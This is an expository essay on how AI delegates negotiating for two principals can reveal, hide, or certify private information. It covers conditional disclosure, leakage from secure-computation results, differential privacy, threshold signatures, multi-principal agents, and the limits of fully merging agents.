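*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, analyzes a case where ordinary disclosure fails. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each. Country A offers to split it, and if Country B rejects the offer, they fight. Suppose B wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B knows its army's strength, but A thinks there is only a 20% chance that B is strong.

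A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, and a strong B expects 0.7. So A has two sensible offers:

- It can offer 0.7, which B always accepts. A keeps 0.3.
- It can offer 0.2, which only a weak B accepts. A then keeps 0.8 with probability 0.8. Otherwise it fights a strong army and expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Its average is 0.66.

A therefore offers 0.2, and if B is strong, they go to war. Both would have preferred any peaceful split that gave B between 0.7 and 0.9. Offering 0.2 remains A's best choice as long as A believes the chance that B is strong is below 0.5/0.7, or about 71%.

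B could prove that its army is strong by inviting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Suppose that if A made a sneak attack on the right place, A would gain 0.05 and B would lose 0.15, and that if A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 0.1. A would not attack blindly, because it would lose 0.025 on average. After an inspection, A would offer B 0.7 and then attack the weak point anyway, leaving B with 0.55. A strong B does better by refusing the inspection and fighting.

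A conditional device lets B admit the inspectors only if A has committed to a fair split and to not exploiting the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton use a split that gives B a share equal to its probability of winning, which is 0.8 for a strong B and 0.3 for a weak one. This rule isn't incentive compatible, because a weak B would want to claim the 0.8 share, but it can't pass the inspection.

| If B is strong | A gets | B gets |
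|---|---|---|
| No inspection, war | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unconditional inspection, then a sneak attack | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Conditional inspection, B receives its chance of winning | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Proof of strength alone | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The agreement in the third row prevents war but leaves A worse off. A must now give even a weak B 0.3 instead of 0.2, so A's average falls from 0.66 to 0.60. A accepts only because B threatens, through its device, to fight if A refuses, which would leave A with 0.5 on average. Other splits would leave no one worse off. For example, if a strong B received 0.75 and a weak B 0.2, A would average 0.69, a strong B would gain, and a weak B would get the same as before.

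### Proving strength alone

B needs a conditional device only because inspection reveals its strength and its weak point together. If a strong B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would do so voluntarily. A would then offer it 0.7, perhaps slightly more since B also expects 0.7 from fighting, and there would be no war. A weak B could not produce the proof. If A knows that a strong B would have produced it, A concludes from its absence that B is weak and offers 0.2. Economists call this chain of inferences unravelling.

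A zero-knowledge proof can separate the two facts. An inspectorate that both countries trust could sign one commitment to B's strength and another to the location of its weak point. B would then prove that the strength in the first commitment is above the agreed threshold, and never open the second. The inspectorate would still learn both facts. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, also treats this kind of partial disclosure as a solution, but warns that it may be hard to limit what a disclosure reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a neural network whose parts are not cleanly separated, so that an agent must disclose all of its parameters or none.

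Sometimes the fact that a delegate would benefit from proving is also the one that is dangerous to reveal. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village at the foot of a mountain has warriors camped somewhere on the slopes. Warriors who camp higher up are tougher, so an enemy that learns how strong they are also learns their altitude. It can then use the altitude to decide where to drop its paratroopers, and the village wants them to land as far from its homes as possible. In the equilibrium they calculate, a village whose strength is below about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 prefers to stay silent. The enemy then offers it nothing and the two sides fight, even though the village was free to disclose any part of its information. A proof that hides everything except strength would not solve this, because strength reveals altitude. The two sides would again need a commitment about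 how the enemy may use what it learns.

### Nobody can certify a preference

Preferences are the hardest case of the anchoring problem. An inspector can count tanks, but there is usually no outside record of how much Ana wants something.

Delegates could gain much from verifying each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe an auction in which even the losers pay their bids, as rival firms pay for lobbying whether or not it succeeds. Suppose two firms value a licence at 80 and 60, and each knows only that the other's value lies between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, they bid 32 and 18, so the first firm gains 48 and the second loses 18. With verified values and binding commitments, the first firm could bid 1 and the second could bid 0. The first would gain 79 and the second would lose nothing. But this works only if the second firm can't falsely claim a value of 90, and a firm's value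 for a licence depends on plans and hopes that no auditor can measure exactly.

Clifton asks how hard it would be for an agent with an explicitly written utility function to prove how much that function favours peace over conflict. He adds that for very complex agents, the only way to find out might be to run computationally intensive simulations of what they would do. A delegate faces a further difficulty because the preferences that matter are its principal's. A proof of inference could show that a particular model read Ana's instructions and derived the number 70 from them. But Ana wrote those instructions, and she can change them to produce a lower number if that gets her a better price.

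Indirect evidence can narrow the possible ranges for Ana's value and Ben's cost. A signed offer of 65 from another workshop would show that Ana has no reason to pay Ben more than 65 for the same thing. A customer's signed order that Ana can fill only in Ben's workshop would suggest a minimum for her value. Ben's electricity bills and other bookings would help estimate his cost. If such records placed Ana's value between 60 and 80 and Ben's cost between 30 and 45, the ranges would no longer overlap. Any price from 45 to 60 would then suit both, and neither would have to report a number.

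But each side will volunteer only the records that improve its own price. Ana's delegate would produce the rival offer and keep quiet about the order. If Ben's delegate knew that the order existed, it could infer something from that silence, as Country A does when Country B offers no proof. Usually it would not know, and the delegates would be left with a range of possible values within which each could still gain by shading its input.

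## What does the agreed result itself reveal?

Even if both delegates enter true numbers and the protocol leaks nothing, the price can reveal those numbers. When the midpoint rule returns 55, Ben's delegate can work out Ana's value as 2 × 55 − 40 = 70, and Ana's delegate can work out Ben's 40 the same way. Encryption cannot prevent this, because both sides must know the price. The delegates can reveal less by choosing a rule whose results depend less closely on their numbers, but they will usually miss more good trades.

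### Working backwards from a price

Shading the numbers doesn't hide them if each side knows how the other shades. In the equilibrium with shaded entries, the price is 53.33 and Ben's delegate has entered 51.67, so Ana's must have entered 55. Her delegate enters (2/3)v + 8.33, which gives 55 only if v is 70. The best incentive-compatible rule charges (v + c + 50)/3, and Ben's delegate can solve that formula for v too. A failed negotiation leaves much more doubt, since after "no deal" under that rule, Ben's delegate knows only that Ana's value is below 65.

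*Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) uses the term "acceptable leakage" for what a party can infer from the public output, and notes that this also occurs with a trusted third party or secure hardware. (Duddu and He found that a language model in sealed hardware can leak more than that through its wording.) Townsend and Zhang encountered the problem when they designed an auction without an auctioneer. Two bidders subtract their encrypted bids to see whose is higher, but either can then work out the other's bid from the difference. To prevent this, they add a jointly run server and multiply the difference by a number neither bidder knows, which hides the size of the difference but not its sign.

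A revealed value can do harm long after the deal. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2025) quotes earlier researchers on companies that win coal leases and must then bargain with railways and equipment suppliers, who would like to know how much the winner can afford. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) mentions a lawsuit alleging that Google used advertisers' true bids to set individual minimum prices for them. Both papers describe a spectrum auction in New Zealand that exposed the government to criticism by revealing how much more the winner would have paid.

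### A fixed price and a yes-or-no answer

Suppose the delegates agree on a price of 50 before either enters anything. Each then enters whether it accepts, and the circuit outputs "yes" only if both do. A "yes" reveals only that v is at least 50 and c is at most 50, so Ana's value could be 50 or 100.

Neither side gains by lying. Ana would miss out on a gain of 20 by refusing if her value is 70, and would risk a loss of 5 by accepting if it is 45. Lying doesn't help her whatever Ben does.

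To see what the rule costs, suppose again that v and c are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100:

- Ana accepts half the time and so does Ben, so they trade in a quarter of all cases.
- When they trade, v averages 75 and c averages 25, so the average gain is 50.
- Over all cases, the average gain is 1/4 × 50 = 12.5.

All the good trades together would create 16.67 on average, so the fixed price captures 12.5/16.67, or 75% of the possible gains.

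| Rule | Is honesty the best strategy? | What Ben's delegate learns from a deal | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, if both are honest anyway | No | Ana's value is 70 | 100% |
| Midpoint, with shaded entries | No | Ana's value is 70 | 84% |
| Best incentive-compatible rule | Yes, on average over the other side's possible values | Ana's value is 70 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50 | Yes, whatever the other side does | Ana's value is at least 50 | 75% |

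Requiring truthfulness causes the drop from 100% to 84%, which the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows is unavoidable. Switching to the fixed price loses another nine percentage points. The fixed price allows a trade between a buyer at 51 and a seller at 49, which gains only 2, but blocks one between a buyer at 95 and a seller at 55, which would gain 40. A rule that tells these cases apart has to use more information about the numbers, so its results can reveal more.

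Secrecy also encourages truthfulness. The 84% rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the deal has no later consequences. If Ben will remember the 70 when they bargain next year, Ana has a reason to enter a lower number this year. The fixed price gives her less reason to understate her value, since Ben learns from a "yes" only that it is at least 50.

The delegates must also choose the 50 without using their secrets. If Ana's delegate proposes a price because it suits her, the proposal itself gives a clue about her secret.

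### Seven answers locate the number

The fixed-price circuit is an AND gate, which *McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) uses as its simplest example of leakage. A party that enters "yes" learns the other's answer, while a party that enters "no" learns nothing, because the output will be "no" either way. Ben's delegate could therefore enter "yes" just to learn the other party's answer, but if the result is binding and Ben's cost is 60, he might have to lend the workshop at a loss of 10.

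That deterrent is weaker when Ana rents the workshop every week and the price can change. Suppose Ana's value is a whole number from 0 to 100. Each week, Ben's delegate picks a price near the middle of the values it still considers possible, and Ana's delegate answers honestly.

| Week | Price | Ana's answer | Her value must lie in | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 50–100 | 10 |
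| 2 | 75 | No | 50–74 | 0 |
| 3 | 62 | Yes | 62–74 | 22 |
| 4 | 68 | Yes | 68–74 | 28 |
| 5 | 71 | No | 68–70 | 0 |
| 6 | 69 | Yes | 69–70 | 29 |
| 7 | 70 | Yes | 70 | 30 |

Each answer roughly halves the range, so seven answers are always enough. In this example, Ben gains 119 over the seven weeks while searching, compared with 70 at a constant price of 50. From then on, he can charge Ana everything the workshop is worth to her.

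If Ana's delegate expects this, it should refuse the price of 62 in week 3. That costs her 8 once, but if Ben's delegate believes the refusal, it will charge at most 61 afterwards, which leaves her at least 9 a week. So honest answers are safe in a single round but not in a series where each answer affects the next price. The delegates can make honest answers safe again by fixing one price for the whole series.

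Limiting the number of rounds with Ben might not be enough. Zinkus and colleagues note that an honest party may unwittingly deal with several adversaries working together. Seven workshop owners who each asked one question and shared the answers would learn as much as Ben did in seven weeks.

Binary search is easy to foresee, but other functions leak in ways that are harder to spot. Zinkus and colleagues built a tool, McFIL, that looks for such leaks automatically. It needs only the circuit:

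1. It starts with all the values the secret could have.
2. It looks for an input that leaves many candidates consistent with each possible output, so that any answer will eliminate a lot of them.
3. It runs the function with that input and discards the candidates that don't fit the result.
4. It repeats this until one candidate remains or no input can separate the rest.

Given only a circuit that compares two people's wealth, McFIL produced an approximate binary search. It plans one question at a time because planning several ahead takes too much computation, so its attacks only approximate the best possible ones. Ana's delegate could run such a tool on a proposed circuit before agreeing to use it.

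Even a total over a large group can reveal one person's data when the group changes. Suppose ten employees securely compute an average salary of 50,000. An eleventh joins, and the new average is 52,000. The total has risen from 500,000 to 572,000, so the newcomer earns 72,000. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) measures how much an average discloses about one person's salary, including when analysts repeat the calculation on overlapping groups. Studies of the gender pay gap in Boston motivated the work.

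### Adding noise

Another option is to make the result slightly random. Differential privacy is a standard for how much randomness is enough. A calculation M meets it if, for any two sets of inputs D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can affect the probability of any result. Changing that person's data can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. An observer who thought two values for Ana equally likely could then become at most 62% sure of one of them after seeing the result, because 1.65/2.65 is about 0.62.

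A common method adds random noise whose average size is the largest change one person could make to the result, divided by ε. If 1,000 people each contribute a number from 0 to 100 and compute the average, one person can shift it by at most 0.1. With an ε of 0.5, the average size of the noise is then only 0.2.

When several calculations use the same data, their values of ε add up. The data's owner can therefore limit the total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering questions once it is used up. With a budget of 0.5, the group of 1,000 could answer one question with an average error of 0.2 or ten questions with an average error of 2 each. Repeating a question also counts against the budget, because averaging the answers could remove much of the noise.

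This works badly for a deal between two people. Ana's number alone can shift the midpoint by 50, so with an ε of 0.5 the noise would average 100 in size, as large as the whole price scale.

The yes-or-no rule does little better. The circuit could report the correct answer 62% of the time and the opposite answer 38% of the time, which meets the standard because 0.62/0.38 is about 1.65. But then Ana and Ben would make only 62% of the trades the fixed price allows, and in 38% of the other cases they would have to trade even though at least one of them had refused. The cases in which both accept contribute 12.5 to the average gain. The other cases would contribute −12.5 if they always led to trade, since v and c have the same average. The average gain is therefore 12.5 × (0.62 − 0.38), or about 3, which is 18% of the possible gains instead of 75%.

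Ana might also have to pay 50 for something worth 10 to her. If she could back out afterwards, the trade would be voluntary again, but backing out would reveal her true answer.

Differential privacy requires a result that hardly depends on any one person, but a good agreement between two people depends heavily on both. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) proposes distorting the function and then computing the distorted version with an ordinary secure protocol. This also gives up some accuracy for privacy.

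Privacy is easier to protect in large groups, where it can also encourage honesty, because someone who barely affects the result has little to gain from lying. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) studies rules that sort participants into categories and use only the number of people in each. If every category is likely to have some members and everyone's stake is limited, these rules meet a version of differential privacy and are approximately truthful. Ana and Ben could still use differential privacy to hide their price from outsiders, for example by letting a rental association include it in a noisy published average of thousands of workshop prices.

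### Rules that ask for less

Haupt and Hitzig offer a way to check whether a procedure collects more than it needs. A procedure violates what they call contextual privacy if the person running it can distinguish between two possible types of a participant that would lead to the same outcome, given everyone else's types. Under the fixed price of 50, a mediator who asks Ana for her exact value violates contextual privacy, because 70 and 71 lead to the same result. The mediator should ask only whether she accepts the price.

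Even that question can reveal an answer that didn't affect the result. Suppose Ana's value is 30 and Ben's cost is 60, so both would refuse. If the mediator asks Ana first, she says no and the procedure ends, although Ben would have refused anyway. Asking Ben first would shift the privacy violation to him. Haupt and Hitzig prove that this happens whenever several people could change the outcome together but none could do so alone, provided that the mediator questions one person at a time. Their *Supplemental Appendix* shows the same conflict in votes. If three people all favour a proposal, no single voter could defeat it, but two could.

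A mediator must decide whose privacy matters most and question that person as late as possible. Haupt and Hitzig design an auction on this principle. Two bidders compete as the price rises, and when one drops out, the next joins at the current price. The winner pays the second-highest value, and nobody finds out how much more the winner would have paid.

Gao and Tang also consider what the bidders learn about one another. In a sealed auction where the winner pays its own bid, the auctioneer sees every bid, but the losers learn only that someone bid more. If the price instead falls until someone claims the item, the auctioneer no longer sees the losing bids, but each loser learns the winning price. Gao and Tang prove that if the auctioneer cannot forget what it hears, either the auctioneer or the bidders must generally learn more than the outcome alone reveals. Some procedures can still be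 changed so that one side learns less without the other learning more. If the winner is to pay the second-highest value, a rising price reveals no more to the bidders than sealed bids would, and it reveals less to the auctioneer because the bidding stops before the winner reaches its limit.

With secure multiparty computation, nobody has to hear the individual answers, so there is no need to choose whose privacy to protect. If Ana and Ben both refused under an AND gate, neither would learn that the other had refused. Haupt and Hitzig still see a use for simpler procedures, since cryptography can take a lot of resources and people may not trust what they don't understand. They cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that it encrypts their messages end to end.

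However, contextual privacy does not limit how much the outcome reveals. The midpoint rule passes the test whenever there is a deal, because any change in Ana's value would have changed the price. Haupt and Hitzig point out that an auction with a different price for every combination of bids would pass trivially. So after removing unnecessary questions, Ana's delegate should also count how many different results the rule could produce for a given number from Ben. If Ben's cost is 40, the midpoint rule gives a different price for each value of Ana's above 40, while the fixed price divides all her possible values into only two groups.

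### What conduct gives away

The delegates can keep a result secret from outsiders until they act on it. Observers can then try to work out which aims would make those actions the best choice. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose the delegates run the workshop together. They multiply each free evening's value to Ana by a secret weight a and its value to Ben by a secret weight b, then give the evening to whoever has the higher result. Carl, who also wants to rent the workshop, knows roughly what each evening is worth to them. He sees Ana get an evening worth 30 to her and 40 to Ben, so 30a is at least 40b, and a/b is at least 1.33. Later, Ben gets an evening worth 20 to Ana and 30 to him, so a/b is at most 1.5. From two evenings, Carl has learned that the ratio is between about 1.33 and 1.5, even though the delegates may have computed it under encryption.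 If he knows that the ratio reflects how well each could do alone, he can also infer that Ana probably has good alternatives.

Carl can learn more by making offers. If the delegates turn down 60 for an evening and accept 75, he knows their limit is between the two, and he can narrow the range with further offers, as Ben's delegate did.

Such inferences are less certain than those made by reversing a price formula, because different aims can lead to the same behaviour. Ana may stay away in the mornings because she has a job, because she dislikes the noise or because mornings cost more. Carl must also assume that the delegates choose well and that he has judged the stakes correctly. But he needs no access to the protocol, and every further action gives him more evidence.

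The parties can hide their aims by acting the same way whatever their private information is, but this can leave one of them worse off. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of a territorial dispute, a strong Country B receives 0.8 of the territory and a weak one 0.3, so any third country that sees the new border learns whether B's army is strong. Giving B 0.7 in either case would keep its strength secret and still prevent war, but Country A would get 0.3 instead of an average of 0.60.

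## How much of a merger can delegates have without disclosure?

Ana's and Ben's delegates can bind themselves to a joint rule, and even put money under joint control, without showing each other their data. Merging completely into a successor agent is much harder, mainly because both sides would stake everything they own on one program, nobody can certify the goals and beliefs they put into it, and neither could leave afterwards. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle, since a successor agent in sealed hardware could hold both sides' secrets without Ana or Ben reading them.

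### Four grades of merger

Dai's choice between trading and merging covers only the two ends of a range. Four grades, from loosest to tightest, are enough to show what changes along the way:

- **A single deal.** The delegates settle one price for one use of the workshop.
- **A standing joint policy.** They fix a rule that decides every week's booking and price for a year, whatever their values turn out to be.
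- **A shared fund.** Ana and Ben each pay 1,000 into an account for buying machines, and an agent can spend the money only if both delegates sign.
- **A single successor.** One agent takes over all of Ana's and Ben's affairs, which is full merging.

| Grade | What each side reveals, and to whom | What each side must verify | What enforces the result | Can a party leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deal | One number, to a circuit or sealed program; the other side sees the result | The rule and the program that applies it | A deposit, or simultaneous release of goods and payment | Yes, until both accept |
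| Standing policy | A new number each week, to the same program; the other side sees a growing series of results | The rule, and that every run uses it | Deposits and jointly signed bookings | On dates fixed in advance |
| Shared fund | Goals and beliefs about machines, to the fund's agent; both sides see the spending | The agent's program and the way the keys were made | Keys that work only together | With the other's signature, or through an exit signed beforehand |
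| Single successor | Everything, to the successor | That it will go on pursuing the agreed goals | The successor's control of all the assets | No |

The sealed negotiation over Ben's invention is a single deal. Stephenson and colleagues describe its enforcement as "ex interim", meaning it works while the parties negotiate. An inventor could instead protect an idea beforehand by keeping quiet, which loses deals, or afterwards by suing, which requires evidence of how the other side used what it learned. Either delegate can leave the negotiation until both have accepted, and the session ends if an agreed time runs out. Bottazzi and Park call the last step atomic because the hardware releases the invention and the payment commitment together or not at all.

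A standing policy saves the delegates from bargaining every week, but it matters when each side can leave. Suppose the policy makes Ben lend the workshop at a loss in busy weeks and compensates him in quiet ones. If he could leave at any time, he would leave just before a busy week. The delegates therefore need to fix the exit dates before either knows which weeks will be busy.

Some agreements are worth making only if nobody can leave later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. Whichever country later pulled ahead would have a reason to withdraw, so they would install automated systems to monitor and enforce the deal.

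### Keys that work only together

A bank can agree to act only on instructions signed with a particular secret key. If either Ana or Ben held the whole key to their shared fund, that person could empty it. A threshold signature prevents this by splitting the key into shares, so that a set number of holders must cooperate to sign anything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "threshold scheme" for any method of distributing a cryptographic task among holders of key shares.

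Schnorr's proof of knowledge becomes a signature if the challenge is a hash of the first message and the text to be signed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) gives the signing equation for one common version as s = r + e × sk, where r is the nonce, e the challenge and sk the secret key. Two delegates can each work out part of this sum and then add the parts. With the same small numbers as before, on a clock with 23 hours, it works like this:

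1. Ana's delegate picks the share 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. Ben's picks 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16. The joint public key is 8 × 16 = 128, which becomes 13. The matching secret is 3 + 4 = 7, but neither delegate knows it.
2. To sign "pay 300 for a band saw", the delegates pick the nonces 6 and 9. They publish 2⁶, which becomes 18, and 2⁹, which becomes 6. The product is 108, which becomes 16.
3. Both hash the text together with the 16 and get a challenge, say 3.
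4. Ana's delegate calculates 6 + 3 × 3 = 15, which becomes 4 because exponents repeat after 11. Ben's calculates 9 + 3 × 4 = 21, which becomes 10.
5. The parts add up to 14, which becomes 3. The signature consists of the numbers 16 and 3.

The bank checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³, and both sides come to 8. It would make the same check if one person held the whole private key, 7, so it doesn't need to know that two signers were involved. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026) points out that the parties can use such a key without reconstructing it. A real protocol must also stop either delegate from choosing its share or nonce after seeing the other's.

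*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a version for larger groups. Any t of n shareholders can sign, and *Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Threshold Vehicular Public Key Infrastructure (VPKI)* (2023) notes that an attacker who controls t − 1 of them cannot. Signing takes two rounds of messages, or one if the signers prepare in advance. If a signer misbehaves, the others can identify it but must abort. *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023) describes this as giving up robustness for efficiency.

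NIST is still collecting reference material on the wider family of threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the final terms of the call in January, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for the end of September and the first half of October.

Joint keys prevent theft, but they don't force anyone to cooperate. Ben could refuse to sign any purchase until Ana agreed to give him a larger say. The delegates could give an arbitrator a third key share and let any two of the three sign, but then Ben and the arbitrator could empty the fund together. If the bank accepts dated instructions, both delegates could instead sign one before anyone pays in, telling the bank to return each side's money after 90 days, and replace it after every purchase. Ana's money could then be stuck for 90 days at most.

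The mathematics doesn't check what the delegates are signing, either, so ordinary code on each side has to confirm that a purchase fits the joint policy before it releases its part of the signature. If Ana's delegate sends its 4 first, Ben's can complete the signature alone and wait a month to see whether the saw gets cheaper. An expiry date in the signed text would prevent that. The keys can protect only things that respond to them, such as a bank account or an electronic lock, and Ben could still get around the lock by replacing it.

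### Whose predictions should the fund's agent use?

The fund's agent needs beliefs as well as goals, because whether a machine is worth buying depends on what happens next. Dai found in 2008 that averaging the two sides' beliefs can make both worse off. In his example, two AIs discover a safe with a combination lock, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each, and an attempt costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Separately, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from an attempt, which is more than 2, so it makes one. A merged AI with averaged beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

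In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what an agent should do instead. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Each principal judges the policy by its own beliefs.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and none 0. An even split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

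No fixed weights produce this policy. Whatever the colour, the robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. At each boundary the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but Critch and Russell show that choosing between them by colour still doesn't produce 27 for both.

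In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch had already derived two rules that a Pareto-optimal agent must follow. The agent evaluates each principal's goals using that principal's beliefs. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the agent has since observed.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9, and Ben puts it at 0.3.

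| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After rain, before rescaling | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Weight after rain | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After a dry day, before rescaling | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Weight after a dry day | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Both like this arrangement beforehand because each, going by their own beliefs, expects an average weight of about 0.69 (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125). In effect, they have bet on the weather. If they agreed about the weather, their weights would never change, and the agent would maximise Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

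This makes secrecy harder, because the agent needs each side's probabilities for anything it might observe, and a probability can reveal the evidence behind it. If Ana is 90% sure that the local timber yard will close, Ben may guess that she has spoken to the owner. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own in response. Delegates that hide their evidence don't meet this condition. A garbled circuit could adjust the weights without revealing either forecast, but Ben would then be betting against someone who may know more than he does, without seeing her forecast. Critch and Russell leave for future work the question of how principals might share information, perhaps in exchange for better weights.

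### Lying about the weather

Critch and Russell take beliefs as known, so they don't study whether a principal would misreport them. A small extension of the rain example shows that a principal would. Suppose the agent divides 1,000 units of money between Ana and Ben the next day, and each one's utility is the logarithm of the amount they receive, so each doubling adds the same utility. The Pareto-optimal policy then divides the money in proportion to their weights.

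| Ana's reported chance of rain | Ana gets if it rains | Ana gets if it is dry | Worth to Ana, as a certain sum | Worth to Ben, as a certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (true) | 750 | 125 | 627 | 601 |
| 0.77 (false) | 720 | 247 | 647 | 560 |

If Ana sounds less sure than she is, she gets 30 less in the case she considers likely and nearly twice as much in the other. Ben is similarly tempted to report a forecast closer to hers. Signed past forecasts would show how accurate each delegate has been, but not what it believes today, so beliefs are about as hard to certify as preferences.

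The bets also make exit more tempting. Critch and Russell add the condition that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled. If either principal could leave with half the fund, Ben would leave after rain, when his weight has fallen to 0.25, and Ana would leave after a dry day, when hers has fallen. In a small domain, the delegates could avoid this by settling each bet immediately in cash and keeping the weights equal. But a successor that handled everything would be settling bets on whatever it observed for as long as it ran.

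### The case that full merging stays blocked

Cryptography may make partial mergers possible but not full ones. This is an inference from the work of Stephenson and colleagues, Critch and Russell, and Dai, who each supply part of the argument but do not draw the conclusion themselves.

Part of the argument is that a successor would have to run a whole model on both sides' private data all day, which would take too much computation without sealed hardware.

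Sealed hardware protects a secret only up to a certain value, though, and a partial merger can stay below that limit. In the model that Stephenson and colleagues use, an inventor whose secret is too valuable can disclose part of it. Suppose Ben's tool is worth 100 with Ana's investment and 60 without, and the hardware can safely protect only 60. Ben then discloses a part worth 60. He receives 48 for it at his 80% share, and the part he keeps is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 to him. His total is 72 and Ana gains 12, compared with 80 and 20 under full disclosure and 60 and 0 under none. Each still gets 60% of the possible gain. A successor can't be limited in this way because, by definition, it receives everything. Anyone who broke into it would control the assets as well as the secrets.

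Being able to leave matters more as the merger grows. A mistake by Ana's delegate in a single deal means she pays one bad price, but if it agrees to the wrong weights in a full merger, she has no separate delegate left to object and no separate assets to take away.

False claims about preferences become more damaging for the same reason. They are also harder to detect outside a market, because utility has no natural unit. If Ana's delegate multiplied all its numbers by ten, the numbers would describe the same preferences, but a weighted sum would count them ten times as much. Money is a common unit for the workshop, but it works less well for health or friendship.

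Inspecting an agent's code would not fully solve this. The agent could change itself beforehand so that it really did consider anything less than 60% of the gains intolerable, and the inspectors would then find a genuine preference.

### A successor that nobody can read

Delegates could still merge fully without disclosure, however. Ana's and Ben's delegates could agree on a successor program, use attestation to check that sealed hardware has loaded it, and encrypt all their files with its public key. The successor could read all the files, but neither Ana nor Ben would learn anything from the transfer. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a language model as the third party. They don't discuss mergers, but a successor would extend that role from answering one question to answering all of them.

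Sealed hardware would also help the delegates prepare. They could compare how well each side would do alone, which affects the weights, and have the hardware delete the session if they failed to agree.

A successor, however, needs to keep memory between runs, which Shumailov and colleagues exclude. That memory must survive a broken chip, and the successor's software will need repairs. Someone therefore has to hold the backup keys and approve updates, or the first serious bug will be permanent. If Ana and Ben do this jointly, they keep a veto, which makes the arrangement a very large shared fund.

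Ben would also learn a good deal by watching. If the successor sold Ana's car, he could ask himself why.

The remaining obstacle is verifying the new AI. Dai expected that two AIs could do this fairly easily while they built it, which is plausible if it contains an explicit utility function that both can read. If it is a neural network, the delegates can confirm which weights the hardware loaded, but they have no known test for what the network will pursue over the next twenty years. A shared fund run by a language model has the same weakness, but Ana and Ben can lose only what they paid in, and the signing code can reject unusual purchases.

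So the claim holds only in a weaker form. Partial merging is easier because the delegates can limit how much they stake, choose rules short enough to check, and keep the option to leave. Better hardware and better methods for identifying a network's aims would make full merging easier too. Partial merging can also lose its advantage. For example, if Ana and Ben ran fifty small agreements in the same enclave, a single break-in could expose them all.

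### Goals that say "my"

Some of a delegate's goals refer to the delegate itself, such as "that my principal does well". Philosophers call these goals indexical, because what "my" refers to depends on who uses it. A successor that copied this goal from both delegates would have two identically worded goals and no way to tell which principal each one referred to.

Naming the principals solves the problem for most purposes. The goals "that Ana does well" and "that Ben does well" mean the same thing whichever agent holds them, and a weighted sum can include both. A name may not be enough if the principal is a company that later splits in two, but a contract can provide for that in advance.

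Selfish goals are harder to translate. Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, distinguishes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its goal depends on its own perceptions.
- Its goal is a fixed condition on the world and contains a detailed description of the agent, written when the agent was created.
- Its goal changes with experience, so that it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed what it has observed.

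Only an agent with the fixed goal would be content to keep its design. An example from the discussion of Dai's essay shows the problem with goals based on perception. An agent is about to be copied, and one copy will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to choose the two units, but afterwards the copy prefers the one unit for itself. The agent therefore has a reason to change its goals before it is copied.

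A weighted sum can include a fixed goal, because the goal is already a description that any agent could pursue. It is unclear what an agent without a fixed goal should contribute. It could write its present goals down as a fixed description. Dai notes that a person might instead regard the changes in their values as a mistake and want to undo them, and that someone who undid all of them would no longer be selfish. Others argue that copies that disagree like this are irrational and should negotiate a common goal. Dai treats the question as unsolved.

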